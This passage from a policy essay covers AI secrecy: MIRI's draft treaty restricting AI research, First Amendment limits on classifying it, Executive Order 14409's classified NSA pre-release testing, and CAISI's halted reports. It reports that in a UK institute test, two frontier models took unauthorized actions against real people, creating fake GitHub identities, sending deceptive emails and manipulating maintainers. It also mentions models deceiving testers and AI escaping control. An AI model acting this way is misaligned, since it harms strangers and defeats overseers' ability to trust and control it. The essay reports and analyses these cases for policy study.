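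Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in a merger. The government could more easily slow or stop American AI development if it had only one project to deal with, and if the people running that project recognized the danger, they could switch to designing tools to enforce a worldwide halt. Barnett and Scher are also less confident than Forethought that having several companies would spread power more evenly. AI could produce extreme inequality even with many developers, and someone trying to seize power could still use methods such as extortion.

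The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so they worry more about which people would control the AI, whereas Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone would control it.

### Would outsiders notice?

The best argument that a single secret project would keep outsiders uninformed comes from how the public learns about AI in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors catch up with its previous product, and the cheaper version of Agent-3 after they approach what it had in January. A week before the second release, it gives the model to outside testers, who find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. Without competitors or customers, OpenBrain would have had little reason to do any of this. Forethought makes the related point that a rival laboratory's engineers can recognize a suspicious result and have a motive to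 publicize it. After a merger, they would be colleagues with clearances and could go to prison for talking.

The best argument on the other side is that outsiders can already see little. OpenBrain hides Agent-2 while it is a private company, without a government order. Real companies also decide how much to reveal. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, pointed out that the public version omits the specific evidence for this.

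A government project could be more open than that. Congress could require it to report its models' capabilities and risks, and inspectors would have one laboratory to understand instead of five. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, outside researchers find the proof against Agent-4 only after they are given access, and a government that controls the project can order it to let them in. The project would also be hard to hide. Barnett and Scher suggest watching for experts who disappear from public view or stop publishing, which is what led Flerov to suspect an American bomb.

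Inspectors with clearances and time to investigate would probably find one project easier to judge than several. But this depends on the government wanting an honest answer in the middle of a race and being willing to act on bad news. Everyone else would see less than they do now. They might infer from missing researchers and new data centres that AI was advancing quickly, but not how quickly. They could not tell from outside a data centre that a model was deceiving its testers, and would probably find out only if someone inside broke the law by disclosing it.

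## Classifying research to stop dangerous AI, and whether US law allows it

Barnett and Scher wanted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI work, and by November 2025 they had helped to draft one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The draft treaty would stop both countries from making the discoveries that Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to make and hide from China.

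### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and smaller runs would need no permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

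Scher and colleagues think these limits would fail without restrictions on research, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks more likely, the same drop would take two years. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

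Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. If progress were steady, the coalition would at least have some warning that its limits were failing, but it might have none before a jump. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computing power that the limits never applied to it.

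### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or for evading the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

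Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. Meta's recipe for Muse Spark, with its tenfold saving, would almost certainly be restricted.

An international office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop all *prohibited* research, and could not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

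Under the treaty, the division would sort research into categories, which it could redefine as conditions change. Every member country would send a representative to the division, which would be part of a technical body under an Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

US nuclear officials have less power than this, since they can remove a subject from the Restricted Data category but cannot add one. Scher and colleagues want the flexibility because nobody knows which line of research will lead to superintelligence. But it would leave scientists unable to tell from the treaty whether next year's work would be legal.

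A broader version of *Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into approaches to AI beyond machine learning. It has no exemption for applications. The MIRI paper's wording would restrict fewer harmless projects but would be harder to apply, because someone would have to judge whether an improvement is significant, possibly before anyone has tested it.

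People would still make forbidden discoveries by accident. Each government would set up a secure system for reporting and containing them, and would share the reports with the Research Controls division. Another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. An American group that found a tenfold efficiency gain would therefore have to keep it from the public, but the Chinese government would learn of it. If the treaty later collapsed, both governments might have records of the methods it had banned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think an uncontrolled race is much more dangerous.

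They give a similar answer to the objection that tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts it is.

### Checking that the research has stopped

A government that stopped dangerous AI research would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, though five would discourage or prevent violations more than detect them.

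To find secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. One model is the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Known AI companies would face closer inspection. Software could scan their code and flag new training methods without showing inspectors the rest of the code. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit results for review before publication, and work in sealed rooms like those Aschenbrenner proposed. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvements, since models should not be getting much better if the limits on computing power and research were both holding.

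The number of people to watch is manageable, at least for now. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggests that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview many of them and pay them to do something else. An international centre founded in 1994 paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do other work, since they might otherwise have sold their skills.

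Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites earlier MIRI research which found that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a secret group would eventually want a big data centre. If it used a monitored one, inspectors could check the training code for methods unknown before the treaty. They could not do this if the group had its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

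AI that can do research would make secret projects easier to hide, because they would need chips but not rare experts, and could copy their AI researchers at will. In 2025 the MIRI researchers thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up progress towards superintelligence very much. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters estimated that AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues expected would make it more invasive.

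Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold yearly gain would shrink to between 1% and 12%. The limits on computing power could then last for decades, unless a remaining researcher made a breakthrough. Scher also warns that a government could misuse the monitoring to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

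### The test for banning a publication

The United States would have to enforce such a treaty at home, where the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal obstacles and concludes that classifying dangerous AI research would have a shaky legal basis. Mark and Scher think such classification is sound policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

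Classifying information does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. In 1971 *The New York Times* obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government had to ask the courts to block publication. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court presumed such a prior restraint unconstitutional and ruled that the government had not justified it.

Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. They treat this as the whole court's rule, but the words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion in *New York Times*. A later court could set a somewhat different standard, though it would still start from the presumption against the ban.

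Only one court, in the *Progressive* case, has directly considered whether the government may stop a publication because its contents were born secret, and the judge granted the ban. Mark and Scher expect the government to have more trouble getting such a ban for AI, because everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They found no clear precedent for banning a publication over a speculative risk, even human extinction.

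The government could also prosecute the author after publication. It seldom does this with leaks, partly because a trial can reveal more secrets. A conviction would also come too late to keep the method secret.

A licence for releasing AI models would be easier to defend than a ban on research papers. Courts accept licensing systems that affect speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal and are subject to judicial review. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think similar reasoning could justify blocking the release of a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons.

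### Algorithms and weights

The government's power may also depend on what someone wants to publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. They base the distinction largely on a case about encryption.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, in two computer programs and later in plain English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and he would need an export licence for all three. He sued, and they later dropped the licence requirement for the paper but not for the programs or the instructions.

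In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the plaintiff in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. It held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If they referred an application to the president, there was no deadline for an answer, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

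To reach that result, the judges had to decide that a computer program can be speech. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and another program must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

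Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. People write training algorithms, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students, but nobody reads a trillion weights or uses them to explain an idea. Weights control what a machine does, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, which, on their reading, the ruling leaves unprotected.

If they are right, the government can more easily stop a company from publishing a model than stop a scientist from explaining how to build a better one. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to control AI through secrecy. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the methods was more urgent than protecting the weights, and the MIRI treaty depends on controlling both.

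The distinction has weak legal support, however. In September 1999 the same court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), so that opinion binds no other court. Later judges have tended to treat software as both speech and a tool, and have often upheld rules aimed at what the software does. One court let criminal charges stand against an engineer who had exported software for simulating nuclear reactions, and others upheld restrictions on computer files for making guns.

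The government could argue that training code is a tool too. This argument might work against a program that anyone can download and run, but it would be weaker against a paper that explains the same method in words and equations, from which a competent reader could write the program. Mark and Scher also expect university researchers to have stronger protection than companies, whose speech courts may treat as commercial.

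AI systems may soon do much of this research. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give AI systems their own speech rights, although they think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses AI to write. The government might therefore be allowed to shut down an AI agent running experiments, but not to stop a scientist from publishing what the agent has found.

### Why Congress would have to act

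Mark and Scher found no existing law that lets an agency classify private AI research in general. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide an issue of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorize it. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so rules on who may do AI research would surely qualify as a major question. Courts also stopped deferring to an agency's view of what a law allows after another ruling in 2024.

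The Defense Production Act is the most tempting substitute for a new law. It lets the president put defence orders first, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information from companies. President Biden used it for his 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that order in court before the government revoked it.

Mark and Scher argue that the Act exists to secure supplies the country needs, and that using it to ban a model's release or a paper's publication would go too far beyond that purpose. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the same Act to shut down five companies' AI projects. If Mark and Scher are right, the companies would have a good chance of winning a lawsuit, provided the court ruled in time for it to matter.

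A new law would have to let officials move quickly. Under the usual procedure, the White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would become about twice as efficient in that time. Congress could exempt an AI agency from these steps, and rules on military matters are already exempt from public comment.

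### What the existing tools can reach

*AI Policy Levers*, a 2021 Oxford report by Fischer, Leung and colleagues, ranked ten existing tools by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. Research funding came first and a born secret rule last. The report considered such a rule very unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, because private companies did most of the leading work, researchers published openly, and many legal experts would think the rule unconstitutional.

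That ranking dates from March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The leading laboratories have since stopped publishing their main advances, and officials now worry far more about AI. The Defense Production Act ranked only eighth, but Biden used it two years later. The report is still a useful guide to what each tool covers.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. An inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. There were 5,915 orders in force in 2020, few of them on private inventors. The inventor may claim compensation but can struggle to prove a loss, because the order keeps potential buyers from learning about the invention. The Act does not cover people who never apply for a patent. A company that keeps its training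 recipe as a trade secret has no reason to apply, and an academic may put a paper online before applying.

**Export controls** cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, the law can treat it as an export to that colleague's country. The government could use this rule to keep an unpublished method from many of a laboratory's own staff, and it used an export control order against Anthropic in 2026. But the rules have traditionally made exceptions for open science. When the Ninth Circuit heard Bernstein's case, the rules exempted most software that was already public or came from fundamental research, though not encryption software.

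The government has more control over research it funds, because it can attach terms to the money. Under NSDD-189, a Cold War directive, agencies are to leave most basic research at universities open, but to decide before awarding a grant or contract whether the results should be classified. Scientists who dislike the terms can turn down the money. Such terms give the government little control over frontier AI research, because private investors fund most of it.

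Officials can also ask scientists to withhold details voluntarily. In 2011 a federal advisory board reviewed two papers about a bird flu virus that researchers had adapted to spread between mammals, and recommended removing details from both. Fischer and colleagues doubted that many AI researchers would agree to such reviews unless the risks became much more immediate.

### When a model might be born secret

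The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects, but Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it may already apply to some AI models. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had learned everything from public sources. The government made the same argument in its case against *The Progressive*.

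The Princeton researchers distinguish between models on a company's own servers and models whose weights anyone can download. A company can filter the answers of a model it runs itself, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. Because it can't filter a downloaded copy, the weights themselves might be secret if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. They might have been born secret when training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the secrecy might extend only to the weights that hold the information. Engineers cannot reliably identify those weights, so officials would probably have to treat the whole file as secret.

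A developer could create such a file without knowing it. People without clearances cannot look up which nuclear facts are secret, so they cannot fully test a model for them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and to tell developers, especially smaller ones without contacts in Washington, how to test their models.

The Act's criminal penalties apply only to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to assume that the editors had reason to believe this once the government had shown the information to be dangerous. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat an AI company the same way, especially if the company had publicly warned that its models might soon pose nuclear risks. That would give companies an incentive to keep quiet about those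 risks.

The Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop someone who is about to break it, so the government could try to block a model's release in advance. The Act might also override state laws on the same risks. Even so, Zhang and Henderson wonder whether secrecy is the right response. If ordinary people can use AI to work out nuclear secrets, it may be better to focus on the steps between knowing a design and building a bomb.

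The Act would not cover a general method for training AI, because such a method contains no nuclear information. The government might be able to suppress a model that could design a bomb, but the Act would give it no power over the method that made the model cheap to train.

### A university paper with a tenfold saving

Suppose a university group finds a way to train language models at a tenth of the usual cost. It has tested the method on small models, without federal money, and has not applied for a patent. It plans to post a paper, the training code and the weights of one small model next Monday. Officials hear about the plan and ask a judge for an injunction to stop the release.

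The government must first find a law that the group is about to break. The executive order on classification doesn't apply, because the government does not own or control the work. There is no patent application to put under a secrecy order and no contract to enforce, and the method has nothing to do with nuclear energy. Export rules might stop the group from sending unpublished code to a colleague abroad, but they are a doubtful basis for banning a paper meant for everyone. The judge could well reject the request for lack of a legal basis alone.

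If Congress had passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, the group would be breaking the law, but the judge would still have to decide whether the ban was constitutional. Officials could easily show that the harm from publication would be irreparable, since nobody can recall a paper from the internet. They would have more trouble showing that the harm would be immediate, because a reader would still need chips, data and probably months of work to train a dangerous model. The harm would also not be very direct, since someone would have to build the model and then misuse it or lose control of it.

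The damage is also uncertain, because the method might not work on large models. The group's lawyers could add that the rest of the field, improving at the threefold yearly rate, would achieve a tenfold saving in about two years anyway. Officials could answer that two years is a long time in a race with China, or that the paper would let people train powerful models below the limits of a treaty. Both are serious arguments for a policy, but neither shows that this paper will surely cause a disaster.

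The judge would probably let the group publish the paper and the code. The government would have a better chance of blocking the weights, but they belong to a small model and matter much less than the method.

Supporters of the MIRI treaty could fairly object that this test is badly suited to AI. By the time officials could prove that a training method led directly to a catastrophe, it might be too late to stop one. Mark and Scher recognize the problem and advise Congress to write the justification for a ban into the law. That could help a judge understand the danger, but Congress cannot lower a standard that comes from the Constitution.

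The result might be different if the paper described a working attack on the encryption that banks use. Criminals could use the attack within days of reading the paper. A judge could see how publishing it would lead to harm, and might at least delay publication while the banks repaired their systems.

The government would also find it easier to keep the discovery secret if it came from a frontier AI company. Companies usually want to keep a tenfold saving from their competitors, so officials might never need an injunction. A request may be enough, as it reportedly was when the NSA wanted a pause in code-breaking research. The First Amendment protects researchers who want to publish, but few of the people doing the most advanced AI research are trying to publish it.

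## The 2026 executive order and secret government testing of AI models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also relies on companies' cooperation. It invites AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order classifies the testing process, which keeps the government's evidence of what the models can do secret. It does not classify the companies' training methods, which a laboratory may still publish, sell or keep to itself.

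The official text of the executive order that the White House sent to the Federal Register is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), omits "Advanced" from the order's name.

### What the order says

Section 3 of the order assigns the testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. De Mooy calls this an NSA-led group. The order names the Treasury first, but the NSA's director makes the most important decision, which is whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director, but does not need their agreement.

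The agencies had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold for a covered model. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to use the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

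In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although several press accounts say they come before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The White House had nearly signed a similar order in May but abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft asked for a review period of up to 90 days. Industry representatives had argued that such a long review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

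The order also says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This provision does not limit officials' powers under other laws, such as export controls, so it is narrower than a promise not to block releases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would miss important models if a major developer declined to take part. It warns that companies might face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding the answers could become a target. The order requires officials to protect this intellectual property. If they do, the companies' methods remain trade secrets even though the government knows them.

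### The end of CAISI's public reports

Until June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tested AI models and published some of its findings. It had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the instruction as a pause in public reports while the government implemented the order.

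Republican senator Ted Budd, who supports the NSA's role, has described what the public lost when CAISI stopped publishing its research. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) credits the centre with showing how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. The centre had also published serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses decide whether to use them. The comparisons also matter to the debate about secrecy, because Aschenbrenner's case depends on how far behind China is.

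Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, still publishes such findings. In July 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called Sol. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figures do not measure how often customers would see this behaviour. The tests still showed that a model can leave its test environment and attack strangers, and the testers did not fully understand why.

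In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked CAISI's assessments and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). Removing them would have made it harder to see how the tests worked, as well as what they found.

The reports had not resumed by November. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun to supervise the staff informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the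 industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not say what was in it. The order had not classified the framework, and observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

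People briefed on those meetings described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logged every user, and employees would have limited access.

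The limit on employees could be the most important rule in the document. Nolan took it to mean that a company would have to restrict its own use of a model while the government examined it. Earlier proposals for regulating AI often ignored internal use, which is how OpenBrain speeds up its research out of public sight in *AI 2027*. Readers cannot check whether the rule stops internal use or only controls who can copy the weights.

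The exclusion of open models also drew complaints. Nolan pointed out that the framework leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. American companies with open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, an article for The Daily Signal, that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open models.

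The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon sent 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received copies, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

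On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. The news site Bot Mutiny describes the refusal in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

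The first of these exemptions is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The government may have classified some or all of the framework since then, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The companies at the August meeting had already heard the contents of a document that the government now says is at least partly classified.

### The summer's interventions

While the agencies were still writing the framework, the government intervened in two major releases. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market.

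Semafor described the measure as blocking foreign nationals from using the models. Export rules can also cover foreigners inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone. De Mooy stressed that customers had no warning that officials could cut off a supplier they relied on, and no published conditions for restoring access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same thing. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. De Mooy writes that the rollout stayed restricted for two weeks, and Forlini dates the model's debut to 9 July. Basic questions about the 30-day review remained unanswered, such as when the 30 days begin and what happens if officials want more time.

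By August about 100 organizations had early access under this system, but the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. A security company with early access can use a new model to find flaws in its customers' software before attackers can use it. Competitors that officials leave out don't get that advantage and cannot find out why they were excluded.

These interventions became public, but in December VandeHei reported that the NSA also scrutinizes unreleased models, and occasionally slows their release, more than the public knows. He described the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime". It is separate from the pause in cryptography research, which concerned work inside the laboratories, not the release of finished models.

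VandeHei did not name the models that he said the administration had "rejected or pulled back", or give dates or a legal basis for those actions. He may have been counting Anthropic's two models, whose shutdown was already public, so the number of secret cases could be small. It is also unclear what rejecting a model means when the review is voluntary. Officials may have threatened export controls, or they may simply have advised against a release and the company agreed. De Mooy thought laboratories probably complied because resisting would be worse for them, and after June they had a recent example of the possible consequences.

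VandeHei did not know why the administration kept this regulation quiet, but he approved of the NSA's cooperation with the laboratories. He considered the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly. That is a good argument for letting the NSA do the testing, but not for keeping Congress or the public from knowing how often the agency stops a release.

### Reasons for secrecy

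The government has explained little beyond the order's general aims, which include defending computer systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft. Forlini could not tell whether officials were hiding the framework for security reasons or to avoid outside criticism.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A realistic test of hacking might use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign governments, and publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen them. Companies might also refuse to hand over a model if they thought officials would publish the results.

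These are much weaker reasons to keep the framework secret, since a rule about how long a review lasts does not reveal any hacking techniques. A columnist at Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government did not yet have much to hide. He compared frontier AI to aviation in the 1920s. If he is right, officials may have been reluctant to publish rules they had not worked out, even though companies were already planning releases around them.

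People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people could see and question the agency's decisions.

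### Publishing the rules and classifying the methods

De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models and keep some technical details secret, but she objects to classifying the whole process. She points out that export rules for encryption stated key lengths openly, so companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the AI review to follow the same division.

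Under her proposal, the government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the criteria for early access. Each review would have a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited delay. The company would get written reasons and could appeal to another government authority.

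The government would publish annual figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also promptly announce any restriction and give a reason. Officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Under this system, the government would already have announced the several unnamed rejections that VandeHei reported as news.

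De Mooy doesn't say who would check that officials withheld only what they needed to. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, addresses a similar problem in an OpenAI proposal that would let companies redact their own safety reports. Khan wants a fixed list of what the reports must contain, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a regulator to hold a confidential full copy. For NSA tests, a congressional committee could hold the full copy. Its members could then check whether officials had summarized the tests honestly for the public, without publishing the tests themselves.

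### What a threshold or a score would give away

The encryption export rules are a useful precedent because they show that a government can publish a limit on key length while revealing little about its codebreaking. A cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An exporter could check its own design's key length against the limit. A foreign government might guess that the NSA could read messages protected by keys below the limit, but it would not learn how.

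A limit on training computation is the closest equivalent for AI. Earlier US rules used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. A company can calculate the figure before training starts, and publishing the limit reveals nothing about the NSA's tests. But computation is a poor measure of danger. With a tenfold reduction in computation like the one Meta reported for Muse Spark, a company could use 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model that used to need 10<sup>26</sup>, well under the US limit. De Mooy would therefore use computation only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

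Publishing a capability threshold carries more risk. If the rule covered any model that can break into a typical company network without human help, a rival would learn almost nothing, since everyone knows this ability is dangerous. If it gave the exact tasks and pass mark, a developer could train a model to score just below the mark. The government could publish the general description and keep the tasks secret. Developers would then know roughly whether the rule covered their models. De Mooy wants them to be able to predict the result before training, but they could not always do so, because nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design the way an exporter can determine a key length.

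Test scores are harder to judge. Suppose the NSA has a test of 200 hacking tasks and announces that a new model solved 120, when the previous best solved 70. The public would learn that the success rate had risen from 35% to 60%, the kind of evidence CAISI is now withholding. Nobody could reconstruct the tasks or the training method from those numbers. A foreign laboratory would learn that 60% was possible and might put more money into reaching it. But once the company released the model, that laboratory could run its own tests and learn much the same thing.

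A detailed breakdown could do harm. If the model solved nearly every task involving one kind of industrial control system, attackers would know which systems to target before the owners had repaired them. The government could publish the total at once and withhold the breakdown until the owners had fixed the flaws. The British institute's findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a real example of results that reveal little sensitive information. Reporting that a model sent deceptive emails warns the people who might receive them without explaining how to build the model.

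The case for secrecy is strongest when a model is unreleased, because publishing its score would reveal that it exists and is worth stealing. Secrecy also harms the public most in this case, because outside testers cannot get the model and measure it themselves. Even an annual total of blocked models could identify one. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so if the government reported one blocked model in a year when only one laboratory had missed a planned release, readers could guess whose model it was. Officials could reduce the risk by publishing the figures several months late and naming the model only after the company had released or abandoned it.

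## The NSA and cryptography research, from the 1970s to December 2026

In April 1978 the US Patent Office barred two groups of inventors from disclosing their encryption devices. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. The NSA had requested both orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, although it had played no part in designing either device.

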